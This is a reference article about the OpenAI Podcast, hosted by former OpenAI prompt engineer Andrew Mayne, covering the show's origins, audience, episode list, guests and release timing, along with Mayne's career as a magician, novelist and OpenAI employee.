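# The OpenAI Podcast and Its Host, Andrew Mayne

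## What the OpenAI Podcast is and how it began

The OpenAI Podcast is an interview show about artificial intelligence that OpenAI has published since June 2025. Its host is Andrew Mayne, a novelist and magician who used to work at the company. Most guests work at OpenAI, and a few others usually come from businesses that use its products or supply the company.

OpenAI is the research company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, helped found it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit still governs it, according to his biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Its podcast is a company show, a podcast that an organisation pays for and publishes about itself. Apple Podcasts lists OpenAI as both the creator and the copyright holder (OpenAI, 2025). The company therefore owns each episode and decides when, or whether, to release it, whereas a newspaper would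 make that decision about an interview with Altman.

### The trailer and the first episode

OpenAI announced the show on 13 June 2025 with a 63-second trailer, "The OpenAI Podcast Is Coming". The trailer's full description was "Coming soon. The OpenAI podcast."

Episode 1 followed on Wednesday 18 June, with Altman as the guest. It lasts 40 minutes and 23 seconds, according to the feed data in MyPodcastData's *OpenAI Podcast*, and OpenAI divided it into eleven chapters. Mayne asked Altman about using ChatGPT as a new father before they turned to OpenAI's business. They discussed GPT-5, a language model OpenAI had not yet released; the New York Times lawsuit and user privacy; whether ChatGPT would carry advertising; Project Stargate, OpenAI's plan for building data centres; and possible new devices.

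The press quickly covered the episode, mostly for two of Altman's remarks. The first was his estimate that GPT-5 would arrive "probably sometime this summer". The Decoder reported it in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*, and Argentina's La Nación did so a day after the release in *Sam Altman, el CEO de OpenAI, adelantó cuándo estará disponible GPT-5*. The second was about his children. Freedman (2025) based a Fortune article on it, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, and Ngo (2025) reported it for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*, crediting Business Insider. The chapter on parenthood takes up a little over three of the episode's forty minutes.

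Most of these articles treat the podcast as the source of Altman's remarks, and they differ in how clearly they identify its publisher. La Nación called it a new podcast from the company. The Decoder described the conversation as "a podcast interview with former OpenAI employee Andrew Mayne", without saying that OpenAI published it. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* attributes the show to Altman himself in the line under its headline, "It's all in his new podcast".

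Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast*, published after Episode 2, was an exception because it covered the show itself. The article places the podcast within a wider push for openness among AI companies and calls the episodes "the closest link we have to the inner thoughts of OpenAI". It wrongly describes the show as weekly. The second episode came 13 days after the first, and the third came 14 days after the second.

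### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI has described the show in two slightly different ways. On its website, it introduces "a series of honest, long-form conversations" with people who build and shape technology inside the company. In a longer, more modest description for podcast directories, OpenAI calls the show "a practical look at how AI is made and where it's going". That description promises conversations with "the people building with and working at OpenAI", on subjects from the development of new features to what users do with them.

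The directory text mentions people who build *with* OpenAI, meaning customers and developers, so it allows for guests who do not work for the company, whereas the website mentions only insiders.

The promises also differ in how easily a listener can check them. The guests and chapter titles make it fairly plain whether the show gives a practical look at how AI is made. Honesty is harder to check, because a listener can compare what a guest says with what OpenAI has published elsewhere, and can notice when an obvious question isn't asked, but can't know what the guest chose to leave out. The directory text closes with a sort of guarantee, "told by the people closest to the work". Those people know the work well, but they also have a stake in how it looks.

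Neither text mentions criticism or says who picks the questions. OpenAI was more explicit in April 2026, when it bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology. In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that the company had a responsibility to make room for a constructive conversation about the changes AI brings. Simo also promised that TBPN would have editorial independence, meaning it could choose its guests, subjects and questions without OpenAI's approval. The two descriptions of the OpenAI Podcast contain no such promise. Simo was writing about a different programme ten months after the podcast began, so her message is better evidence of how OpenAI thought about publicity in 2026 than of why it started a podcast in 2025.

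The podcast's directory description stayed the same for most of the first year and was then shortened. In June 2026 the subtitle on Play Podcasts' listing was "Andrew Mayne in conversation with OpenAI". By the time Episode 22 came out, the show's page on Acast, which hosts its audio, had only "Conversations with OpenAI". These short versions no longer mention honesty or practicality. They are franker in one respect, because they present the company, rather than individual engineers, as the other party to the conversation.

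### The reasons Mayne gave

Mayne gave a fuller account on 24 June 2025, six days after Episode 1, on The Attention Mechanism, the AI podcast he makes with his friend Justin Robert Young. In the episode *Meta Podcasting* (2025), he said OpenAI had approached him and encouraged him to bring up the controversies around the company, including the New York Times lawsuit and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it. Mayne said companies do not normally seek out such subjects, but OpenAI wanted to engage with them. Young, who had also worked on Episode 1, said OpenAI asked them in its notes to push harder.

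Mayne also complained about gossip, saying that people spend a lot of time "trying to read the tea leaves" about OpenAI when the answer is often in a blog post or paper the company has already published. Young gave the example of Q*, a rumoured research project that drew much speculation after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Young said a published paper had already described the work.

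If that is right, a good part of the podcast's job is to have guests explain and draw attention to information that was already public. Mayne also hoped for news. He was pleased to have got a more specific time for GPT-5 from Altman, and joked to Young that people now had no reason to listen. He thought later episodes would probably break news about upcoming features.

Mayne was open about a more ordinary motive, saying that OpenAI has stories it wants to tell and directions it wants people to know about. He mentioned agents, which are AI systems that keep working on a task by themselves instead of giving a single reply. His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that works in the background for a while before it delivers an answer. A company that expects to sell more products like this has an obvious interest in getting the public used to waiting for answers.

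Young added a historian's reason, that companies growing this fast soon become institutions. He thought it exceptional that one of them would record a series of conversations about where it stood while it was still building the product it would be known for.

All this comes from two people who were making the show, and Mayne said he was "obviously" biased because OpenAI had asked him. They can reliably report what the company told them, but their account of why it wanted a podcast is the company's own explanation. The first episode partly supports them, since its chapter list includes about two and a half minutes on the lawsuit and user privacy. Musk has no chapter, though Mayne said he and Altman discussed him.

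### The people behind the camera

The same conversation is the best source on how the first episodes came about. Mayne attributed the long preparation to the pace of "the corporate world" and admitted that he and Young had been hinting at the project on their own show.

The team they described was small and felt like a group of friends. Mayne said Young did most of the work, from logo placement to working out which questions would make the best use of Altman's time. A producer, Brett, was "our buddy". Matt was the cinematographer, and another camera specialist had helped out. The two men also thanked Jesse, Eric and Will, and credited Will with turning work round very fast. Mayne's wife advised on clothes, did make-up and gave notes on the edit.

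Nobody in that list of thanks is there as an OpenAI employee. But Young's remark about notes shows that people at OpenAI reviewed the work and commented on it, rather than simply posting a finished programme from an outside team. According to Young, the comments were all requests for tougher questions. Mayne said this was the only pushback they ever got, though the public had heard only one episode at that point.

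Young also publicly took responsibility for distribution. He told listeners that the podcast was on every platform, and that if they found one without it, they should write to him and he would fix it.

### How an episode reaches its audience

OpenAI releases each episode as audio and video. The video goes on its YouTube channel, where a forty-minute conversation was somewhat unusual. On 25 June 2025, the channel had 299 videos averaging about five and a half minutes, according to vidIQ's *OpenAI YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

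Acast hosts the audio for both the OpenAI Podcast and The Attention Mechanism. It stores the sound files and publishes a feed, a machine-readable list of episodes with their titles, dates, lengths and notes. Apple Podcasts, Spotify and many smaller directories read the feed and display new episodes, so the notes OpenAI writes, including chapter times, appear in the same words on each site.

The trailer appears in the feed beside the full episodes, so directories count it as an episode, although OpenAI never gave it a number. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast* therefore lists 21 entries, even though the newest is Episode 20.

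### How many people watched and listened

Episode 1 almost certainly did not get 1.7 million YouTube views in its first day. MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5, AGI, and AI Privacy in OpenAI’s First Podcast* reports more than that many views in under 24 hours without naming a platform, but vidIQ recorded a gain of about 191,000 views for OpenAI's entire channel over 18 and 19 June combined. If the 1.7 million figure has any basis, it must come from somewhere other than YouTube.

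The channel's totals allow a rough estimate of the real audience there. The channel gained about 374,000 views from 18 to 22 June, compared with 94,000 in the previous five days. If the older videos kept drawing their usual traffic, about 280,000 of those views went to Episode 1 and anything else OpenAI posted that week. This estimate is only an order of magnitude, because the tracker's numbers are not precise. On 23 June the channel's total views fell by nearly 800,000, perhaps because YouTube corrected its count or OpenAI took videos down. Subscriptions did not visibly jump. The channel had been adding 10,000 subscribers about every ten days before the launch, and it reached the next 10,000 on schedule.

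Only chart positions are available for the audio version, and they rank a show against others without measuring how many people listen. Young called the podcast "a top tech podcast, according to the charts" in its first week, but did not give a position. The earliest recorded positions are from late July 2025, when Episode 3 was the newest. From 24 to 28 July, the show ranked 32nd to 35th among technology podcasts on Spotify in the United States and 39th to 44th in the United Kingdom, according to MyPodcastData. On Apple Podcasts, it ranked highest in the United Kingdom, where it was 13th on 27 July and 18th a day later.

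The podcast had fallen a long way in Apple's charts by the following spring. Rephonic's *OpenAI Podcast* lists its positions from some point between mid-May and early June 2026, when Episode 19 was the latest. Four countries appear in both this set and the earlier one.

| Apple Podcasts, technology chart | 28 July 2025 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18 | 106 |
| United States | 51 | 152 |
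| Canada | 37 | 216 |
| Germany | 56 | 160 |

The show's ranking fell in all four countries, which is unlikely to be chance. Some loss of novelty after a launch with Altman would be enough to explain it. But two rankings nearly a year apart cannot show a steady decline, because rankings change from day to day. In France, the show went from 86th to 55th overnight in July 2025.

Rephonic also gives the podcast an average of 4.3 stars out of five from 132 ratings, a small number for a company whose YouTube channel had 1.57 million subscribers in the month the podcast launched. Not all of the ratings are about the programme. One reviewer gave it one star and called for the authorities to dismantle OpenAI and arrest everyone in it.

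## Andrew Mayne's work as magician, novelist and OpenAI employee

Mayne joined OpenAI in 2020, after more than twenty years in magic and almost ten as a published novelist. He told an OpenAI audience in 2023 that he had "a very unconventional background" for the company.

### Magic and television

Mayne has performed his illusions on five continents, according to *Andrew Mayne*, a profile by the technology podcast network TWiT. According to an unsourced account, he worked a summer in a circus as a teenager and was performing at resorts and on cruise ships by nineteen, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

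His first book of stage illusions, *Solo-X*, came out in 1996 and included a method for walking through a mirror. He then developed what he called "shock magic", which combined large illusions with the blunt manner of street performers. In one trick he pulled a bowling ball out of a paper bag. The Creative Penn (2022), a podcast for writers, introduced him as the author of more than fifty books on magic. Other counts reach fifty only by including DVDs and manuscripts, so some of these are probably not conventional books.

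Mayne says in *About Andrew Mayne* that he also worked as a creative consultant for magicians including David Copperfield, Penn & Teller and David Blaine.

His television series *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne* began on the American cable channel A&E on 13 January 2014. In *AI Literacy* (Brundage and Mayne, 2023), a pair of talks for OpenAI's online community, Mayne says he had wanted to create an educational series and ended up "swimming with sharks and doing prank shows".

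Mayne's educational work involved James Randi, a magician who exposed psychics and offered a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power under test conditions. According to one unsourced account, Mayne was the principal investigator for that challenge for five years. His own biography doesn't mention this, but describes a separate programme that used magic to teach critical thinking in public schools, with support from Randi's and Johnny Carson's foundations.

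### Novels and sharks

Mayne has published more than twenty novels, starting in 2011. *Black Fall* was a finalist for a 2018 Edgar Award, which the Mystery Writers of America give for crime writing. His best-known book is probably *The Naturalist* (2017), a thriller that began a series. By his own account, it was the best-selling book on Amazon for six weeks. Variety reported in June 2026 that ABC was developing a television adaptation of the series.

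He kept writing while he worked at OpenAI, with six novels published from 2021 to 2023.

In 2019 he swam with great white sharks in a Discovery Channel special, *Andrew Mayne: Ghost Diver*, wearing an underwater stealth suit he had designed. While preparing, he built AI models based on sharks and used them in a virtual-reality training simulator. According to *Andrew Mayne*, Kilpatrick and Fortman's notes to an interview on their podcast about prompting, that work led him towards text models.

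### How he got into OpenAI

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued text by predicting what should come next. Mayne had built simple text generators himself and could see how much better this one was. In *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*, he recalls replying to the announcement by jokingly asking whether OpenAI had any advice for a novelist who would soon be out of work.

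He then read every sample of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI released. The one he remembers best was a news story, several hundred words long, about unicorns in the Andes. It began coherently but became inconsistent, giving the unicorns more than one horn. Mistakes like this interested him because he thought they showed how the model worked. He argues that a small model's limits are easy to see and that a larger model can have the same limits in a less noticeable form.

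Someone at OpenAI heard Mayne talking about GPT-2, and the company invited him to test the next version, GPT-3, before the public knew much about it. Mayne points out that many people were invited, but he used his access unusually heavily. He devised rough tests of how long a prompt could be before the model could no longer follow it. He also showed the team behind OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use the model, what worked and what only seemed to work. The team had business customers who wanted to know what GPT-3 was good for, and started sending him questions.

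At first Mayne meant to start a business. He built an app called AI Channels, which OpenAI featured when it launched its API in June 2020. He writes in his notes on prompting that GPT-3 was too expensive and too slow for a consumer product, so he shelved the app and took a job at OpenAI.

Mayne probably joined OpenAI in the second half of 2020, since in June the company was still presenting his app as an outside developer's work. He writes on his blog that he joined as an engineer on the Applied team, which turned OpenAI's models into products. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, the team began that summer and was still a handful of people in October, when OpenAI had about 150 staff.

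Mayne calls himself OpenAI's first prompt engineer, meaning the first person there whose work was to find written instructions that got a model to do a task well. His formal title was Member of Technical Staff (Creative Applications). The biography that FreedomFest, a conference, published for his 2026 appearance calls him "one of the company's first prompt engineers", which is safer because OpenAI had no official prompt engineer post that would settle who came first.

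### One of his GPT-3 prompts, step by step

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so in 2020 it could not reliably follow a plain request as ChatGPT does. A user who wanted a blog post had to write something that looked like the start of one and let the model continue it. In 2023, Mayne described this skill as working out where the model had seen a similar pattern before, then getting it to complete that pattern.

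In *Early Sentence-to-Email Prompts*, Mayne reprints his original 2020 prompt for turning a sentence into an email. It consists of five short notes, each with the sender's name at the end and a finished email underneath.

| Note | Greeting in the email | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank John for the book. Andrew" | Dear John | Your friend |
| "Tell Big Burger I appreciate the great service. Kathy Powell" | To Whom it May Concern | Sincerely |
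| An invoice to Kelly Watkins for $500, from David | Dear Ms. Watkins | Sincerely |
| An invitation to Amanda and Paul for a party, from Jenny | Dear Paul and Amanda | Regards |
| "Ask George how the plans are coming along. Wilma" | Hey George | Best |

Mayne wrote the first four pairs to set the pattern. Every email has a subject line, a greeting, a short message and a signature, and in most pairs a row of three hash signs separates the note from the email. He never asks for an email, so only the examples indicate the task to GPT-3. After four notes that are each followed by an email, the most likely text to follow a fifth note is another email.

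The email to the restaurant has a formal greeting and the emails to friends have warmer ones, so the pattern includes matching the tone to the reader. The emails also contain pleasantries that were not in the notes, such as Andrew telling John he hopes to hang out soon, so a model that continues the pattern will also add some padding.

The fifth note is the real request. Mayne does not label the email to George as the model's work, but GPT-3 probably wrote it, because it lacks the hash signs that end the three emails before it.

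This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without further training. Mayne advises people to keep their examples consistent, though his own were a little untidy. The first pair has no hash signs, and the subject line of the party invitation reads "Part Friday night!"

OpenAI included one of Mayne's email examples in GPT-3's documentation at launch. He thinks he came up with the idea but isn't certain, and he is happy to let anyone with an earlier claim take the credit. He is ambivalent about the result, because people now use a model to expand a sentence into an email and recipients use another to shorten it again.

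Mayne's prompt for Musicbot, a chatbot that discusses only music, contains example exchanges with a line before each answer that records whether the user's question is about music. When a user asks whether Frank Sinatra was an astronaut, the line is marked "No" and the bot declines to answer. Mayne explains in *GPT Demo Set List* that the extra line had GPT-3 classify a question before responding, which made it harder for users to sneak in unrelated requests.

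The independent writer Gwern cited one of Mayne's experiments in a long essay on GPT-3 that collected what people had found it could do. Mayne had used the model's search function to look for films by abstract descriptions of their plots. Gwern thought this showed that the function did much more than match keywords.

Mayne used Musicbot and a dozen other prompts to show GPT-3 to reporters, politicians, developers and OpenAI's board members. He later realised that he had arranged them in a fixed order, something like a magician's set list. The first item was the opening of the Gettysburg Address as a string of numbers. It showed that GPT-3 processes text as numbered fragments, called tokens, instead of letters or whole words. A favourite for non-technical audiences was having the model rewrite a dense passage about Jupiter for a seven- or eight-year-old.

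Mayne himself compares demonstrating models to magic, but this is little evidence that stage magic taught him to interview people.

### Science communicator

In 2021 Mayne became OpenAI's science communicator, a job much closer to interviewing than his previous one. Steve Dowling, a former Apple executive who ran OpenAI's communications, created the role because he thought the company should explain its work instead of waiting for the media and schools to catch up.

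Mayne described the job in his 2023 talk, when he still held it. He made explanatory videos and graphics, briefed policymakers, and gave reporters background before they spoke to OpenAI's scientists, for example on what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind GPT). He said OpenAI preferred to have visitors talk to researchers rather than spokespeople, and the podcast later took much the same approach.

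Mayne found it hard to measure success. One encouraging sign was that the media kept reusing graphics and examples from a video about DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

Mayne's working method is the part of his career most relevant to interviewing researchers. He half-jokingly described it as getting very smart people to explain things to him, having them simplify the explanation twice, and then taking credit for passing it on. He often used an internal channel where staff could ask for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, anonymously if they were embarrassed. He also invited new colleagues in departments such as finance to ask him about any term they did not understand, since he probably had the same question.

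Mayne said that to understand technical papers he had to read them slowly, look things up and break the ideas down several times. He judged a simplification by whether it let people make an informed decision. His example was calling an AI system a prediction machine, which helps people see why it might give a wrong answer once and a right one the next time, without assuming that it is broken.

By his account, the researchers he learned from were "very eager to communicate", so the job gave him more practice with willing experts than with people who would rather not answer.

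He was also still testing models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on the model that followed GPT-3.5, credits him under "novel capability discovery". His posts suggest what such work could involve. Mayne writes that OpenAI staff began testing GPT-4 internally in the summer of 2022, and that one of the first things people tried was Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word. Because the model reads tokens, it can lose track of individual letters. To solve this, Mayne put each letter in its own brackets so that the model could follow them separately.

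### When he left

Mayne left OpenAI between the end of August 2023, when he gave his talk and was still its science communicator, and May 2024, by which time the notes to a podcast interview, *Discussing Prompt Engineering and recent OpenAI developments*, described him as "ex-OpenAI". He writes that he moved on "after four years", which must be rounded up if he started in the second half of 2020.

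He says he wanted more time to experiment with the technology and help other founders use it. He stayed in touch with the company, which asked him in 2025 to host its podcast. He has called the show an excuse to talk to former colleagues and meet newer employees.

### His other podcasts

Mayne had plenty of experience with podcasts by then. He published iTricks.com, a magic news site that was running by 2007, and produced five podcasts about magic through it. He also hosts *Weird Things* with Brian Brushwood and Justin Robert Young, his partner on The Attention Mechanism.

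Mayne and Young may have known each other since at least 2010. A December 2010 profile of Mayne in Magic magazine carried the byline Justin Young. The profile called Mayne one of the decade's most prolific creators of magic.

### Interdimensional and Zero Shot

Mayne runs a consultancy, Interdimensional, which helps companies use AI. According to a speaker biography, *Andrew Mayne*, the firm also helps AI laboratories find out what their most advanced models can do. OpenAI credited him with similar work on GPT-4.

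OpenAI appears to be a customer of Mayne's firm. In *Andrew Mayne, AI Keynote Speaker*, Mayne lists it among eleven organisations whose teams he helps to use AI, along with Microsoft, John Deere and Deloitte. The list does not separate his consulting from his talks or give figures, so OpenAI's share of the business is unknown. Since the list includes ten others, the firm probably does not depend on OpenAI's fees. It does use his past at OpenAI as a selling point, advertising one of his talks as "an insider's perspective" on the next decade of AI.

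His other venture is Zero Shot, a venture capital fund that backs companies at their earliest stages, in fields that include robotics, energy, education and AI security. Private Equity International's *Zero Shot* lists him as one of the general partners, who manage the fund. Venture Capital Archive, a directory of investors, puts the fund's size at $100 million and its investments at between $250,000 and $1.5 million each.

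The name comes from zero-shot prompting, which means giving a model a task without any examples. Mayne's email prompt included examples, but he also wrote a post recommending zero-shot prompts for many GPT-3 tasks.

Zero Shot is connected to OpenAI mainly through its people. Mayne founded it with Shawn Jain and Evan Morikawa, who had led much of the Applied team's engineering, and the directory describes it as "anchored by OpenAI alumni". Former OpenAI staff also advise the fund, including Dowling, who created the science communicator job that Mayne held. The fund's returns, however, depend on how well its start-ups do, and an AI start-up may be OpenAI's customer or its competitor.

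## Format, release dates and guests

In a typical episode, Mayne spends about forty minutes talking to two people from OpenAI about something they work on. Fourteen of the 22 episodes have two guests, four have one, two have three, and Episodes 7 and 8 have four.

OpenAI often pairs a researcher, who can explain how the model works, with someone responsible for the product, who can explain what people do with it. Episode 19, on image generation, has the researcher Kenji Hata and the product lead Adele Li. Episodes 2, 11, 14 and 16 have similar pairs.

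Many episodes open with how the guests got into their subject. Episode 5, for example, starts with its two guests' high school in Poland. The middle chapters usually cover how a product or result came about. Six episodes end with tips, advice or favourite uses, such as "power tips" for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, in Episode 9 and advice on learning mathematics with ChatGPT in Episode 17. Four more episodes have an advice chapter earlier, mostly for students or researchers. Much of this advice also serves as customer support, since it assumes that the listener uses OpenAI's products or soon will.

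The chapter times are a rough guide to what an episode covers. Episode 3 has 22 chapters and Episode 7 has four. Most of Episode 8's chapters last almost exactly three minutes, so whoever made them probably divided the episode more by time than by subject. The last chapter of Episode 15 begins ten seconds before the end.

The list below combines the dates and lengths from MyPodcastData with the two latest episodes on OpenAI's Acast page. Guests who do not work for OpenAI are in italics.

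| No. | Date | Length | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 Jun 2025 | 40:23 | OpenAI's plans | Sam Altman |
| 2 | 1 Jul 2025 | 67:17 | ChatGPT | Nick Turley, Mark Chen |
| 3 | 15 Jul 2025 | 65:09 | Jobs and the economy | Brad Lightcap, Ronnie Chatterji |
| 4 | 30 Jul 2025 | 59:38 | Education | Leah Belsky, *Yabsera*, *Alaap* |
| 5 | 15 Aug 2025 | 40:23 | Progress towards general AI | Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor |
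| 6 | 15 Sep 2025 | 50:39 | Coding | Greg Brockman, Thibault Sottiaux |
| 7 | 8 Oct 2025 | 60:39 | Start-ups | *Caleb Hicks*, *Dani Grant*, *Zach Lipton*, *Lee Robinson* |
| 8 | 13 Oct 2025 | 28:49 | Chips | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, *Hock Tan*, *Charlie Kawwas* |
| 9 | 13 Nov 2025 | 74:21 | The Atlas browser | Ben Goodger, Darin Fisher |
| 10 | 20 Nov 2025 | 48:12 | Scientific discovery | Kevin Weil, Alex Lupsasca |
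| 11 | 2 Dec 2025 | 28:40 | GPT-5.1's personality | Christina Kim, Laurentia Romaniuk |
| 12 | 19 Jan 2026 | 49:41 | The AI industry | Sarah Friar, *Vinod Khosla* |
| 13 | 9 Feb 2026 | 25:34 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Asad Awan |
| 14 | 16 Mar 2026 | 30:54 | Healthcare | Nate Gross, Karan Singhal |
| 15 | 25 Mar 2026 | 37:26 | The Model Spec | Jason Wolfe |
| 16 | 16 Apr 2026 | 44:25 | Life sciences | Joy Jiao, Yunyun Wang |
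| 17 | 28 Apr 2026 | 43:28 | Mathematics | Sébastien Bubeck, Ernest Ryu |
| 18 | 6 May 2026 | 37:38 | Supercomputer networks | Mark Handley, Greg Steinbrecher |
| 19 | 14 May 2026 | 29:22 | Image generation | Adele Li, Kenji Hata |
| 20 | 4 Jun 2026 | 41:17 | A mathematical proof | Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu, Lijie Chen |
| 21 | Jun 2026 | 44:22 | Testing models | Tejal Patwardhan |
| 22 | 16 Jul 2026 | 41:23 | Motor racing | Joyce Ruffell, *Chase Holden* |

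### Cadence and length

OpenAI released the first five episodes about two weeks apart, with gaps of 13, 14, 15 and 16 days. The schedule then became irregular. Episode 8 came five days after Episode 7, while Episode 12 came 48 days after Episode 11, over the winter. The busiest stretch was the spring of 2026, when OpenAI released Episodes 16 to 20 in seven weeks.

The median gap between these dates is about 15 days, and the average is closer to 19 because of a few long breaks. Both are much shorter than the monthly schedule given in the show's Play Podcasts listing.

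Episodes run from 25 to 74 minutes, with a median of about 42, and they have become shorter. The median was nearly 51 minutes for the eleven episodes of 2025 and just over 41 for the eleven of 2026. Five of the 2025 episodes lasted about an hour or more, and none of the 2026 episodes reached 50 minutes. The longest episode is about the Atlas browser, a new product, and the shortest is about advertising, one of OpenAI's more contentious business decisions.

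### The outside guests

The episode notes list 46 guest appearances by 44 people, since Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, each appeared twice. Ten were by outside guests, in Episodes 4, 7, 8, 12 and 22. The number of outside guests may be slightly higher, because Episode 10 has a chapter of nearly four minutes called "A fusion physicist shows what GPT-5 can do", but OpenAI doesn't name the physicist or say whether that person took part in the conversation.

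Episode 4 features two college students, Yabsera and Alaap, who are connected to OpenAI as ChatGPT users. Belsky, the company's head of education, talks first, and the students come on after nineteen and a half minutes. The remaining forty minutes cover their experiences with AI, how their professors are adapting, and cheating. The students also discuss trying Study Mode, a ChatGPT feature Belsky explains earlier. OpenAI identifies them only by first name, so a listener can't tell where they study or how the company found them.

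Mayne recorded Episode 7 at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, in front of a live audience for the first time. He interviewed people from four start-ups in turn, for 12 to 18 minutes each: Hicks from SchoolAI, Grant from Jam.dev, Lipton from the healthcare company Abridge, and Robinson from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

All four guests build products with AI, and their place at a developer event suggests that their companies are OpenAI customers, though the episode notes don't describe any contracts. Cursor's connection is more complicated because OpenAI was also offering Cursor's users its own coding agent, Codex. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), published three weeks earlier, advertised an extension that runs Codex inside Cursor's editor.

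Episode 8 has the most senior line-up. Altman and Brockman appeared with Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, and Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business. Their companies had just agreed to deploy specialised AI chips and networking equipment that would draw 10 gigawatts of power, with installation to finish by the end of 2029. Broadcom is helping to develop the chips and is also a supplier, so all four guests had a direct interest in the deal they were discussing.

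The outside guest in Episode 12 was Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI. He appeared with Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. In the episode notes, OpenAI introduces Khosla as the firm's founder but doesn't mention the firm's stake in OpenAI. The omission matters because the longest chapter, at more than nine minutes, is about how the AI boom differs from the dot-com bubble, and both guests stood to gain if investors believed that it did.

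Holden, the outside guest in Episode 22, hosted a podcast about NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, then used ChatGPT and Codex to help build RaceTek Systems, a business that analyses racing data. The other guest, the OpenAI researcher Joyce Ruffell, works with the IndyCar team Chip Ganassi Racing on tools for finding useful information in car, driver and simulator data. The episode notes call this a research collaboration, but it is also a sponsorship. On its page about the team, OpenAI announces that it will be the "full-season primary partner" of the No. 10 car in 2027 and promotes a line of joint merchandise.

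Every outside guest used AI products, did business with OpenAI or had invested in it. No guest came from a rival AI laboratory, a government, a newspaper or a campaign group, and none appeared as an independent researcher. The gap is noticeable even in less contentious episodes. Episode 4 has a chapter on how professors are adapting but no professor as a guest, and Episode 20 discusses how to verify a proof but has no mathematician from outside OpenAI.

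### From executives to researchers

OpenAI staff made the remaining 36 appearances, 18 in each year, but the mix of jobs they held changed markedly. The table below sorts all the guests by title, counting the chief economist as a senior executive and the head of the model-testing team as a researcher.

| Appearances by | 2025 (Episodes 1–11) | 2026 (Episodes 12–22) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 8 | 1 |
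| Product, engineering and department leads | 7 | 4 |
| Researchers | 3 | 11 |
| Network specialists | 0 | 2 |
| Outside guests | 8 | 2 |

In its first months the show relied on guests journalists already wanted to hear from. Altman, Brockman, the chief operating officer, the chief scientist and the chief research officer had all appeared by mid-October 2025. Friar was the only senior executive to appear in 2026, and most of the researchers who replaced the executives were much less well known. The podcast may have lost some listeners as a result, but its guest list came closer to OpenAI's promise of conversations with the people who do the work.

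The podcast's subjects moved towards science at the same time. Episode 10 was the only one in 2025 devoted to science, though Episode 5 discussed the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2026, Episodes 14, 16, 17 and 20 covered medicine, the life sciences and mathematics.

The two mathematics episodes came out five weeks apart. In Episode 17, Ryu, a mathematician, describes using ChatGPT as an assistant in solving a problem that had been open for 42 years. Episode 20 is about an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old proposal by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. OpenAI credits the central discovery to the model, which is a general-purpose one. By then OpenAI had a good reason to feature its researchers, because they had results that were interesting even to people who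 didn't plan to buy its products.

### Episodes timed to announcements

At least five episodes came out on the same day as an OpenAI announcement about the same subject, or a day later.

| Episode | Released | OpenAI's announcement | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 Sep 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming | 15 Sep 2025 |
| 8 | 13 Oct 2025 | Chip agreement with Broadcom | 13 Oct 2025 |
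| 13 | 9 Feb 2026 | First test of advertising in ChatGPT | 9 Feb 2026 |
| 16 | 16 Apr 2026 | GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research | 16 Apr 2026 |
| 18 | 6 May 2026 | Public release of a supercomputer networking protocol | 5 May 2026 |

Five episodes match OpenAI announcements in both subject and date, which is too many to be a coincidence. A shared date alone could easily be accidental, because OpenAI publishes so much. OpenAI (2025) makes the link explicit at the end of its Broadcom announcement, where it tells readers to listen to Episode 8.

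That episode also gave reporters news that wasn't in the written announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) quoted Brockman as saying on the podcast that OpenAI had used its own models to help design the chips, with "massive area reductions" as a result. Broadcom's shares rose more than 9% on the day of the announcement.

The advertising episode stays closer to the official text. Its notes list the same three commitments as OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026): ads will be separate from answers, conversations will stay private from advertisers, and users will have control. Episode 16 similarly accompanied OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which at first offered the model only to approved business customers in the United States, so most listeners could not try the model its makers described.

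Episode 18 is the most technical of the five. It explains Multipath Reliable Connection, a set of rules for moving data between the processors that train a model. These processors work in lockstep, so one late transfer can leave many of them idle. The protocol splits each transfer into small packets, sends them along hundreds of paths at once and stops using any path that seems to have failed. The episode is a spoken introduction to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a fairly difficult document that describes the protocol at length and includes animations by Handley, one of the episode's two guests.

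In episodes released on launch days, Mayne usually asked about something that outsiders had not yet had time to examine. Other episodes came out later. Episode 19 covers what people had done with OpenAI's Images 2.0 since its launch, and Episode 20 came out the month after the mathematical result, late enough to discuss how people had responded.

### The show in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, Episode 22 was still the latest episode on OpenAI's Acast page, 126 days after its release. That was more than two and a half times the longest earlier gap between episodes. The page had no notice that the show had ended or changed format.

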